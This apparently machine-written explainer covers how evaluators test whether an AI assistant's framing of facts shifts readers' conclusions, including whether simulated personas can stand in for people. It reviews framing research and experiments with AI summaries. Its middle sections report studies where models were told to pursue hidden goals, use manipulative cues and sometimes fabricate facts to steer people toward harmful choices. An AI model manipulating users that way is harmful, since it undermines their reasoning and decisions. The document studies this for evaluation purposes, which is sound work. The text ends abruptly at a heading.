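# Simulated human subjects in tests of whether an AI assistant's presentation changes people's conclusions

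## What a presentation-invariance evaluation measures and why simulated people are used

A presentation-invariance evaluation tests whether how an AI assistant presents the facts changes what readers conclude. The evaluator rewrites an answer to change its presentation but not its facts, gives the original and the rewrite to separate groups of readers, and compares what the groups believe or choose. The difference between their average judgements is called the conclusion shift. The logic comes from experiments on framing (describing the same outcome in different terms), which psychologists have run on people for more than forty years.

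Assistants built on language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it) need such a test because an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. Checking each claim would turn up no errors, yet readers may still come away with a different view than a plainer account would have given them. Detecting this takes readers, usually a great many, so researchers have begun to prompt language models to take their place. Each simulated subject gets a persona prompt, a short description of a person's age, views and traits, then reads the answer and responds as that person might. This is quick and cheap, but whether simulated subjects react to presentation the way people do has to be tested separately.

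### One answer, two versions

A patient asks an assistant about an operation. In version A of the answer, the assistant writes that 90 of every 100 patients survive it, and in version B that 10 of every 100 die. The rest of the answer is identical. This is gain-loss framing, which describes the same outcome in terms of either lives saved or lives lost.

Before anyone reads either version, the evaluator has to check that the facts match. This takes more than subtracting the survival rate from 100% to get the mortality rate, because both versions must also cover the same period. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces statistics from an earlier study of lung cancer treatments. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 lived through the post-operative period, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. The same operation therefore has a 90% survival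 rate in the post-operative period and a 66% mortality rate over five years. A rewriter who drops "in the post-operative period" from one version has changed the facts.

The evaluator then randomly assigns each reader to one version, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what they read. Each reader states a conclusion, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how willing they would be to have the operation, and the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's.

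Keeping the information the same across versions is harder when one of them includes a story. Suppose the assistant adds a paragraph about a retired teacher who had the operation in March and was back in her garden by June. The paragraph is meant to add vividness, the concrete or emotional quality of a presentation, but readers also learn from it that recovery can take three months. A fair comparison version has to state plainly that one patient, a retired teacher, resumed gardening three months after surgery. Combining survival or mortality figures with the story or the plain statement gives four versions, each read by a different group. The evaluator can then also test whether the story influences readers more when it appears with mortality figures.

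Subtracting averages can hide shifts that cancel out. If the story makes half the readers more willing and the other half less willing by the same amount, the difference in averages is zero even though every reader has shifted. An evaluator who suspects this has to compare shifts among different kinds of reader, and so estimate their susceptibility, which is how far a given feature of presentation moves a given reader's conclusion.

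### The invariance principle

The test is based on invariance, a rule of decision theory. In Tversky and Kahneman's words, "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They list invariance among four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk, and rank the four by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists have rejected cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which the options turn out alike. Transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, is open to question. Invariance and dominance, the rule that a chooser should take an option that is better in one state and no worse in any other, seem essential to them. Theorists seldom state invariance as an axiom. For example, those who model a gamble as a random variable have already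 assumed that its wording makes no difference.

People still break the rule. In the lung cancer study, 18% of respondents who read survival figures preferred radiation therapy to surgery, compared with a much larger share of those who read mortality figures. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this advantage seems greater when described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than as raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

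But people do obey invariance when they can easily see that it applies, as Tversky and Kahneman also point out. In one of their problems, 150 respondents were shown two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the respondents, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. That pair has the same odds as the opposite pair (the risky gain and the sure loss) and pays $10 less either way, yet only 3% chose the opposite pair. When the experimenters added up the amounts and offered each pair as a single gamble, respondents invariably chose the better one.

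Each version goes to a separate group because an ordinary user of an assistant sees only one answer. A reader who sees both the survival and the mortality figure can work out by subtraction that they are equivalent, and will probably answer consistently.

### Producing fact-preserving pairs in bulk

One person can write a matched pair about one operation, but evaluators who need thousands of answers use language models to write the material. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in enough detail to show where it fails. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 scenarios with a choice between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. A model rewrites the scenario or the options to emphasize a particular value, stress near or distant consequences, or make the text more vivid. The instructions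 for a vivid rewrite allow dynamic verbs, the present tense and physical detail, but forbid new events, consequences or arguments.

Another model then scores each rewrite from 1 to 5 on whether the facts survive, whether a reader can notice the framing, whether the text avoids open advocacy, and whether it reads naturally. The pass mark for facts is 3, which the rubric gives to a rewrite that adds or drops one or two peripheral details. Rewrites that fail go to a different model for another attempt. Average fact scores were between 4.4 and 5. Hwang and colleagues also had three researchers trained in linguistics and discourse analysis score rewrites on the same scales. The human and automatic scores for factual match correlated at 0.62, the lowest correlation of the four criteria.

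The automatic judge therefore tracked human rankings least well on the quality that makes a pair valid, and the printed examples, which all received full marks, support this. In one dilemma, the original asks whether to sacrifice a child to prevent a disaster that "might" end civilisation, and presents only the success of the sacrifice as certain. The rewrite makes the disaster "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice "the one action" that will prevent it. Both changes bear directly on the choice. In the vividness example, a judge who "must stop immediately" on news of a ruling becomes a judge who halts mid-sentence, which turns an obligation into something already done. If readers responded differently to the two versions in such a pair, the evaluator could not tell whether they were responding to the presentation or to the new facts. A person ought to read at least the pairs that produce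 the largest shifts.

Hwang and colleagues also ran a control in which the text was paraphrased without any framing. They tested their pairs on decisions made by models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Across three small open models, value-laden rewrites reversed 36.3% to 47.2% of decisions on average, compared with 18.0% to 21.5% for paraphrases. Vivid rewrites reversed 8.6% to 17.4%, but plain paraphrases reversed 11.3% to 18.5%, so the reversals are not evidence that vividness had an effect. A test with human readers could include the same control by adding a group that reads a neutral rewording of version A.

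### Influence by presentation, and manipulation

If the pair is sound and the groups still differ, presentation has influenced the readers. Some definitions could reasonably class this influence as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "rational persuasion" only for influence that supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. It describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias. A framing effect seems to fit that description well.

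A shift shows that readers of A and readers of B reach different conclusions, but not which group, if either, has the facts in proportion. Some choice of presentation is unavoidable. A physician has to quote either survival or mortality, and one who quotes both has to put one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) warns that this does not excuse manipulation, just as the inevitability of bumping into people on a crowded train does not excuse shoving a rival out of the door. Still, without a neutral version to measure from, the size of the shift alone cannot show which version, if either, is manipulative.

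Sometimes the more emotional version is the better one. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, considers a physician who quotes survival rates because she knows her patient is likely to overestimate the risk. The article also describes two doctors who show patients the same vivid video of what may happen without surgery. One believes the video will help the patient appreciate the consequences, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot and wants to trigger fear. Blumenthal-Barby objects only to the second, because of the damage to trust between doctor and patient. A presentation-invariance evaluation would record the same kind of shift for both doctors.

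A more usable criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, is that a person's attention goes wrong when too much of it falls on something less relevant to the choice. If the retired teacher's story crowds out the 10 deaths in 100, it has made the reader's judgement worse. But if the reader had been so afraid of surgery that they barely considered recovery, the same story may have corrected an oversight. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs evidence besides the shift, such as answers to questions about what readers understood, or the conclusion they settle on after seeing both versions.

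A frame can also carry information. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* introduces information equivalence, a stricter condition than logical equivalence, which two frames meet only when a listener can draw no choice-relevant inference from the speaker's decision to use one of them. Speakers tend to describe things in terms of what has increased relative to some reference point. A surgeon who used to lose 20 patients in 100 and now loses 10 will be inclined to say that 90 survive, so a patient can reasonably take that wording as a sign that survival has improved. In an experiment, the evaluator picks the frame at random, so the wording carries no such information, but the readers don't know that. Part of the shift in their conclusions may therefore come from a sensible inference that doesn't hold in the experiment.

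Many accounts of manipulation also require an intention. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds this requirement awkward for AI systems, which are usually thought to have no intentions even if their influence on people can look manipulative. The evaluation avoids the question of intention by measuring effects on readers, so its result doesn't support a moral judgment without further argument. This is true even of a null result, because versions A and B may mislead readers equally, or an attempt at manipulation may fail, and Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt itself as a harm.

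### What it costs to ask people

Δ_human is the average conclusion of people who read version B minus the average conclusion of people who read version A. The effect size d is Δ_human divided by the standard deviation of the responses, which measures how much individual readers differ. In an invented example, willingness to have the operation averages 60 after version A and 57.5 after version B, with a standard deviation of 25, so Δ_human is −2.5 and d is −0.10. This shift is small, but it may not be trivial if a million patients read the answer.

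How many readers would it take to detect it? With n readers per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), in units of the standard deviation. At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an experiment to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting the size of d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

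n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.5 this comes to about 63 people per version, which a research group can recruit in an afternoon. For d = 0.10 it comes to about 1,570, because a shift one fifth as large needs twenty-five times as many readers. Comparing any two of the four versions in the running example at that precision takes about 6,300 people in all. Testing for a difference in susceptibility, such as whether the story moves older readers 0.10 standard deviations further than younger ones, takes about 3,140 people in each of four groups, because the evaluator has to compare two shifts, each with its own noise.

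Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants for nine studies of a single model, across three subject areas and three countries. At 1,570 people per version, that is enough to test six versions of an answer. A developer who wanted to check 200 answers for shifts of 0.10 would need about 628,000 readers, and the same number again after the next round of training. Even then, a non-significant result would not prove that there was no shift. That would require an equivalence test against a margin fixed in advance.

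### What the model is asked to do

Language models can reduce this cost in several ways, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The most literal way is for a model to play a single reader. It is given the persona of, say, an anxious 70-year-old, reads version B and answers as that person. Tests that run over a conversation need this, and so does training against simulated users, where the assistant needs someone to respond to. This is very hard to do well because the responses have to be right for this particular reader, not just for readers in general.

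An evaluator who only wants Δ_human doesn't need the model to predict each person's response accurately. The evaluator can show the model both versions and ask what each group would say on average, or have it simulate many personas and average their answers. Errors about individuals do no harm if they cancel out. Only the difference between the two averages has to be right, and it can be exactly right even if the model puts both averages 15 points too high.

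Alternatively, the model may only flag features likely to bias a reader, such as a mortality figure with no time period or one happy patient used to represent a hundred, without estimating their effect. This is closer to editing than to simulation, and a flagged feature may not change what readers conclude. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. A flag is therefore a reason to test a passage's effect on readers, but a poor substitute for testing it.

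### False alarms and misses

When a model stands in for readers, the evaluator can calculate the simulated shift, Δ_sim, which is the average conclusion of simulated subjects after version B minus their average after version A. The simulation works for this pair of versions to the extent that Δ_sim matches Δ_human.

The simulation can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the presentation changes only the simulated readers' conclusions, for example if they react strongly to "10 of every 100 die" but people given the same answer do not. A miss occurs when only people's conclusions change, for example if the detail about the retired teacher's garden persuades them but the simulated readers weigh the 90 and the 10 as before. If both groups shift but in opposite directions, the simulation has made both errors, because it shows a shift that did not happen in people and misses the one that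 did.

False alarms and misses have different consequences. After a false alarm, a developer may rewrite a harmless answer or delete a story that helped people understand their situation, but a follow-up test on people can catch the mistake. After a miss, nobody has a reason to run that test. An evaluator who uses simulated readers as a first screen should therefore accept a fair number of false alarms to keep misses rare, but one who plans to publish the simulated result as a finding about people needs to avoid both errors.

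Adding more simulated readers reduces neither error. With 100,000 per version, the standard error of Δ_sim falls below 0.005 standard deviations, so the evaluator knows very precisely how the model responds to the two texts, but the gap between Δ_sim and Δ_human does not narrow. Akbulut and colleagues likewise say they used human participants, despite the expense, because a test on simulated users is limited by how faithfully the simulation reproduces real ones.

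## Experiments on real people: framing, vividness and AI-written answers

Psychologists have run many experiments on how framing, vividness and victims' stories affect people, but the results are less consistent than the developer of a simulator might hope. Studies of gain-loss framing agree on the direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than three. It is unclear whether vividness and victims' stories have much of an effect for a simulator to reproduce. Newer experiments, in which people read AI-written text or talk to an AI, are often larger, but most change the facts along with the presentation.

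### Gain-loss framing

The best-known test is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two versions describe the same programmes, yet 72% of those who read about lives saved chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people tend to avoid risk when thinking about gains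 and seek it when thinking about losses.

The two versions are less equivalent than they seem. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will live, since it doesn't mention the other 400, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. Some of the shift may come from these different readings. Dropping the time period from a survival rate creates a more serious version of the same problem.

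Later estimates of the framing effect are smaller than the original result, which works out to a d of about 1.1. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories reran the same set of experiments, gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a d of about 0.6, about half the original. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers, found an average d of about 0.31. This does not contradict the Many Labs figure, because it averages over many tasks and designs, some of them quite unlike the disease problem.

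These figures don't measure exactly what an evaluator of AI answers needs to know. In the disease problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, whereas a patient who reads that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation is judging a single option. A simulator that accurately predicts choices in the disease problem could still mispredict the patient's judgement.

### Vividness and stories

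In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and found little support for the idea that vivid messages persuade better than dull ones. Concrete wording and pictures usually did no better than plainer versions of the same message. Case histories did often outweigh statistics, but the two differ in content as well as vividness.

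Taylor and Thompson suggested that the missing factor was attention. A vivid message may have an advantage when several messages compete for it, but people in a laboratory read whatever the experimenter gives them. Someone who has just asked an assistant a question probably also reads the whole answer if it is short. If they skim a long answer, a vivid paragraph may have more of an advantage, and an experiment that makes people read every line will then underestimate it. An experiment with simulated subjects will underestimate it too, since a language model takes in the whole text.

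Follow-up work by Taylor, Thompson and their collaborators in 1988 explains why the belief survives. People expected colourful messages to persuade others, even though the colour made no measurable difference to their own attitudes. This affects the choice of simulation method, because a model asked to predict what readers would conclude may also wrongly expect vivid writing to persuade them.

Meta-analyses comparing the persuasiveness of stories and statistics have also produced mixed results. Allen and Preiss (1997) found a small advantage for statistics. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that in health messages, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that statistics were generally stronger, but that anecdotes were stronger when readers were emotionally involved, for example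 when the threat was severe or the decision concerned their own health.

So the effect of the retired teacher's story in the surgery example may depend on the question that follows it. Patients might rely on the figure of 10 deaths in 100 when asked to estimate the risk, but on the story when asked whether they would have the operation. A simulator that applies one general "vividness effect" to both questions would miss this difference.

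### One victim or many

Charities have long acted as if an appeal about one named child raises more money than an appeal about a famine. The experiment most often cited for this identifiable victim effect is small. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 in single dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and an envelope for donations. Some letters had a picture of a little girl and a short description of her, while others gave facts about starvation in Africa. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the facts, which is a d of roughly 0.9 based on the reported spread of donations.

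Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In this group the effect almost vanished, because donations to the girl fell to $1.36 while donations after the factual letter hardly changed, at $1.26. Language models' training text includes many descriptions of this research, so the group that read the lesson may be the fairer comparison for a simulated donor.

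Each letter also contains information that the other lacks, so the two differ in more than presentation. Small and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment that came closer to holding the facts fixed. People received a request to help build a house for a needy family, and the request said either that the family "has been selected" or that it "will be selected". Neither version identified the family. Contributions were significantly larger when the request said the family had already been selected. The two versions still differed in one fact, whether the family had been chosen, but that has little bearing on how much the family needs a house.

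The effect is much smaller across the wider literature. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis estimated the advantage of a single identified victim at about d = 0.10. Maier and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of the Small study with about a thousand online participants and found no effect.

The null result doesn't refute all the earlier work. If a thousand people are split into two equal groups, the 95% margin of error on d is about 0.12 in either direction, so a null result is compatible with a true effect of 0.10 but hard to reconcile with one of 0.9. Either the original result was due to chance, or something about receiving five dollar bills on a campus and being left alone with an envelope greatly affects the outcome.

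### Which human effect should a simulator match?

Suppose a simulator produces a d of 0.6 on the disease problem. That looks excellent compared with the Many Labs result, but it is about twice Kühberger's average and about half the original effect. If the simulator then produces 0.10 for identifiable victims, it agrees with the pooled estimate but misses nearly all of the effect Small and colleagues found, and it is a false positive if the replication is right. A developer who can choose the benchmark after seeing the result can make almost any simulator look good.

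Some of this spread is sampling noise. Small and colleagues had roughly 30 people in each group, so the standard error of d is about 0.26. Even a simulator that reproduced the true effect exactly would miss the measured effect by more than 0.5 in about one in twenty experiments of that size. With 1,000 people per version, the standard error falls to about 0.045, and a gap of 0.5 would be strong evidence that the simulator was wrong.

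Larger samples don't remove the rest of the spread, because the effect itself seems to vary with the wording, the population and what people stand to lose. The average human effect of framing may therefore not describe the situation an evaluator cares about. A proper test of a simulator needs people from the relevant population to read the same texts and answer the same questions. Ideally, it would use two such human samples, because the agreement between them shows how much agreement one could reasonably expect from a simulator.

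Published effects are also a biased sample, since journals have tended to prefer striking results. A model that has learned from the psychology literature might reproduce its findings accurately and still overstate the effects in real people.

### Experiments that moved an AI summary around

The experiments on AI-written text that come closest to presentation-invariance evaluations changed where a summary appeared. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written two summaries of these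 results for each topic, and was instructed to emphasise only the benefits in one and only the harms in the other.

Only presentation differs between top and middle placement. A summary emphasising harms lowered attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more at the top than in the middle. For summaries emphasising benefits, the difference was 0.10 standard deviations in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Placement had no detectable effect on people's intentions or the policies they supported.

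These null results are weak evidence of no effect. Xu and colleagues planned for about 400 people per condition, which is enough to detect an effect of d = 0.20 but far too few to detect one of 0.10. So a simulator that showed a small effect of placement on intentions could be accurate.

Whether people saw a summary at all mattered more. People who saw a benefit summary with the search results rated the product or practice 0.25 standard deviations more favourably than those who saw only the results, and people who saw a harm summary rated it 0.27 less favourably. Harm summaries also shifted intentions by 0.21 and policy support by 0.23, while benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. Xu and colleagues point out that the summaries added no information to the page, but each summary repeated one side of the evidence. This is closer to issue framing, which stresses some considerations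 over others, than to rewording a fixed set of facts. Someone who stopped after the summary would also have received different facts from someone who read the whole page.

Benefit summaries influenced attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic and among those who trusted AI more. Harm summaries showed no such pattern for attitudes, but they did have more influence on intentions and policy support among people who trusted AI more. A simulation that averages over personas could match the overall shifts and still get these differences wrong. Familiarity is hard to test, however, because participants rated it after reading the page, which may have changed how familiar they felt.

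*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment using the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages. The 278 participants considered buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or a set of user reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they had not yet seen. The two groups therefore read the same kinds of material about each product and differed only in the order in which they read it.

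The order mattered most. Whatever people read first anchored their judgement, and only user reviews could shift an existing anchor. AI summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also gave a rating at each stage, which ordinary shoppers don't do, so some of the anchoring may have come from wanting to be consistent with their earlier answers.

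Wang and colleagues also varied whether the summaries and reviews were positive or negative. Negative summaries had the larger effect, but they differed from positive ones in content, which a sensible buyer ought to respond to. To turn a positive camera summary into a negative one, the researchers kept the sentence structure and reversed the claims, so that a fast autofocus became a slow one.

The participants said they preferred the user reviews, and often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. Their explanations are therefore a poor standard for judging a simulated reader. A model could give the same reasons people give, including a preference for reviews by real customers, without changing its conclusions as they did.

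### When the summary changes the facts

Search and shopping summaries can alter the impression a text gives, even though they are usually written with no instruction to take a side. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models they tested.

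An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), explains how the measure works. Another model labels the source and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the fraction of pairs whose labels differ. The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. This version tested fewer models, and its overall score was 21.86%.

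This work counts a changed label as a framing change, but the content often changes too. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's price, apps and light weight, but dislikes its storage and battery and plans to return it. The summary keeps the complaints and the return but cuts most of the praise, including the light weight, and the label changes from neutral to negative. The label also doesn't measure whether any reader would reach a different conclusion.

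UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Both the university and the published abstract describe the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

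This is a very large shift, but the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews, depending on the model, went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The 32 points therefore show what can happen when a summary reverses a review, but they don't estimate how much summaries change purchases in general. They would be a bad target for a simulator that reads ordinary summaries.

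### Conversations with a persuasive model

When people talk to a model, the experimenter no longer controls the text they read, because each conversation is different. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in this setting. Roughly a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal. Another third talked to a model that had the goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. The rest turned over static information cards instead.

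The cards were also one-sided. In the policy studies, for example, they argued for or against a proposal, just as the model did. The studies therefore compare two kinds of persuasion, and don't show how far either group's views ended up from those they would have formed with neutral information. Chatting also differs from reading cards in the arguments presented, the length of the exchange and the chance to ask questions, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of presentation.

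Participants gave a view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted people who began neutral or on the favoured side as strengthened if they moved further towards it, and people who began on the other side as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. They compared the odds of each outcome with those in the card group. Participants could also act on their conclusions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus. In the finance studies, they could stake a bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, and in the health studies, they could trade some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

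In finance, both versions of the model strengthened and flipped more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to stake money. In policy, both did better than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but not on donations. In health, the model with manipulation instructions flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the model without them strengthened fewer. The health cards took the form of focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model looks weak there.

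In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed policy beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts, however. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour, while disparaging an outside group or casting doubt on the person's surroundings was associated with more change in beliefs.

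These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of cues and outcomes they examined. Causation could also run the other way, since a model may use fear appeals because someone is already resisting. Even so, the data give little support for building a simulated reader that yields whenever it meets a fear appeal.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons of outcomes, so a human benchmark from one country may be wrong for another. The researchers also generated synthetic conversations, in which the model used manipulative cues more often than it had with real people. They think this is because real and synthetic participants interact differently. A simulated user can therefore distort an evaluation by changing how the assistant behaves, even before the user's conclusions are measured.

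A smaller trial with a similar comparison found large effects. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One agent was meant to act in the user's interest. Another had a hidden aim of steering the user to a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

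In the emotional problems, 42.3% of responses switched to a harmful option after a conversation with the agent that had only a hidden aim, 41.5% after one with the agent that also had tactics, and 12.8% after one with the neutral agent. In the financial problems, the corresponding figures in the results section are 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3%. The abstract instead gives 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral agent, so the size of the financial effect is somewhat uncertain, but the gap is at least 23 points either way.

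The tactics did not detectably increase these rates, although with around 40 people per group the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents differed in what they recommended and could leave out or invent facts to support it. Nearly 4% of the tactical agent's replies in the financial problems contained fabricated information. So this trial, like the DeepMind studies, measures the effect of an assistant with a bad goal. An assistant that presents accurate facts in a lopsided way may have a much smaller effect, and a simulator that does well on one kind of assistant could do badly on the other.

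### Deliberation as a standard

These experiments don't show whether the AI's influence was welcome, except where the researchers decided in advance which option was harmful. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a standard for political questions, which have no agreed right answer. They compare the influence of AI conversations with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, receive balanced materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again. They hope that people who disagree about a policy can still accept such a poll as a fair way to change one's mind about it.

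Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, covering tax, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. In their experiment, 4,088 people each gave their views on a group of related proposals and then talked to one of six models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel as a control. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the change in the original poll.

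Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and those about chatbots, and it did not appear in the control group. The spread of opinion, however, narrowed by 0.13 points on a 10-point scale in the polls and widened by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, though the widening did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank in the polls but not after the AI conversations.

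People in this experiment could discuss whatever they liked with the model, so the content varied along with the presentation. The standard could still be useful in a test that holds the facts fixed. If two versions of an answer about energy policy lead readers to different conclusions, the evaluator could check which version moves them in the same direction as deliberation did. This would partly supply the neutral reference point that a conclusion shift lacks.

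It would only work for questions already put to a deliberative poll, which excludes the patient deciding about surgery. It would also judge a version by the conclusions readers reach, so an answer that frightened them into the deliberated view would score as well as one that explained it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching outcomes don't imply matching mechanisms, and advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

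## Framing experiments run on simulated people

Few framing studies of language models compare simulated subjects with real people who read the same texts and answered the same questions. Most measure only how much framing shifts the model's answers. If they compare that shift with human results at all, they use a figure from the psychology literature.

### A political experiment rerun with personas

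In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) reran an issue-framing experiment by Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo. In the original, Americans rated federal spending in five areas: crime, terrorism, help for the poor, health care and economic stimulus. Four groups first saw a news-style text about one of these issues other than help for the poor, and a control group did not. Comparing each group with the control group on all five questions gives 20 effects. The four on-topic effects, where the text and the question concern the same issue, averaged just 0.10 standard deviations among real people.

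Bang and colleagues used two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, to simulate 400 respondents for each text. The prompts gave each persona's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The average on-topic effect was 0.64 standard deviations on Qwen, more than six times the human figure, and 0.45 on Gemma, more than four times. With groups of 400, the standard error of a single effect is only about 0.07, too small for sampling noise to explain the gap. Qwen's effect rose slightly, to 0.69, when the researchers adjusted the simulated control group's answers to match real opinion and applied the same adjustment to the other groups, so inaccurate baseline answers don't explain the gap either.

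Qwen got the pattern mostly right. Its 20 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, compared with only 0.59 for Gemma's. But correlation doesn't measure whether the effects are the right size, so a simulator that multiplied every human effect by six would still have a perfect correlation. This grid may also be fairly easy to match, because a simulator can reproduce much of the pattern just by shifting answers about crime after a text about crime and leaving other answers unchanged.

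A simulator like this could still help a researcher choose which of several rewrites to test on people, but it could not be used to estimate Δ_human. Detecting an effect of 0.64 takes about 38 people per version by the earlier sample-size formula, but detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 1,570. A researcher who used Qwen's estimate to plan the human test would therefore recruit far too few people and probably miss the effect.

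Bang and colleagues mainly wanted to make simulated respondents differ from one another as people do. With demographic personas, models answer as if everyone followed a party line. Across three surveys, the models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Their latent-predisposition personas also specify how closely the simulated person follows politics, how much they care about each of six values, and on which issues they disagree with their own party. A program draws these traits at random, without using any real respondent's answers, and assigns more disagreements to simulated people who rarely follow politics.

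These personas reduced the average on-topic effect to 0.39 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma. The correlation with the human grid hardly changed on Qwen (0.84) and rose to 0.70 on Gemma. The typical error across the grid (root mean square) fell from 0.44 to 0.21 on Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.15 on Gemma. Despite this improvement, human effects are so small here that predicting no effect anywhere would probably have been more accurate than using either model.

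The extra traits may help because they give the persona prior opinions. When the prompt is short, a text about crime can be nearly the model's only basis for answering a question about crime, whereas a person also draws on years of opinions and experience. But the evaluator has to know which opinions to supply. Bang and colleagues found that departures stated for some issues did not carry over to issues the prompt left out. In the surgery example, each simulated patient might need a prior attitude to surgery, and the mix of attitudes would have to resemble that of real patients.

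Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, is a simpler way to shrink the effect. With the same adjustment to real opinion, a temperature of 2 brought Qwen's effect down from 0.69 to 0.55. But this gets closer to the human average by making each simulated person's answers more random, while real people mostly give the same answer when asked twice. On a different survey, common remedies such as higher temperature and invented life stories left Qwen's personas only 33% to 59% as consistent as people over ten days.

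### When the prompt names the experiment

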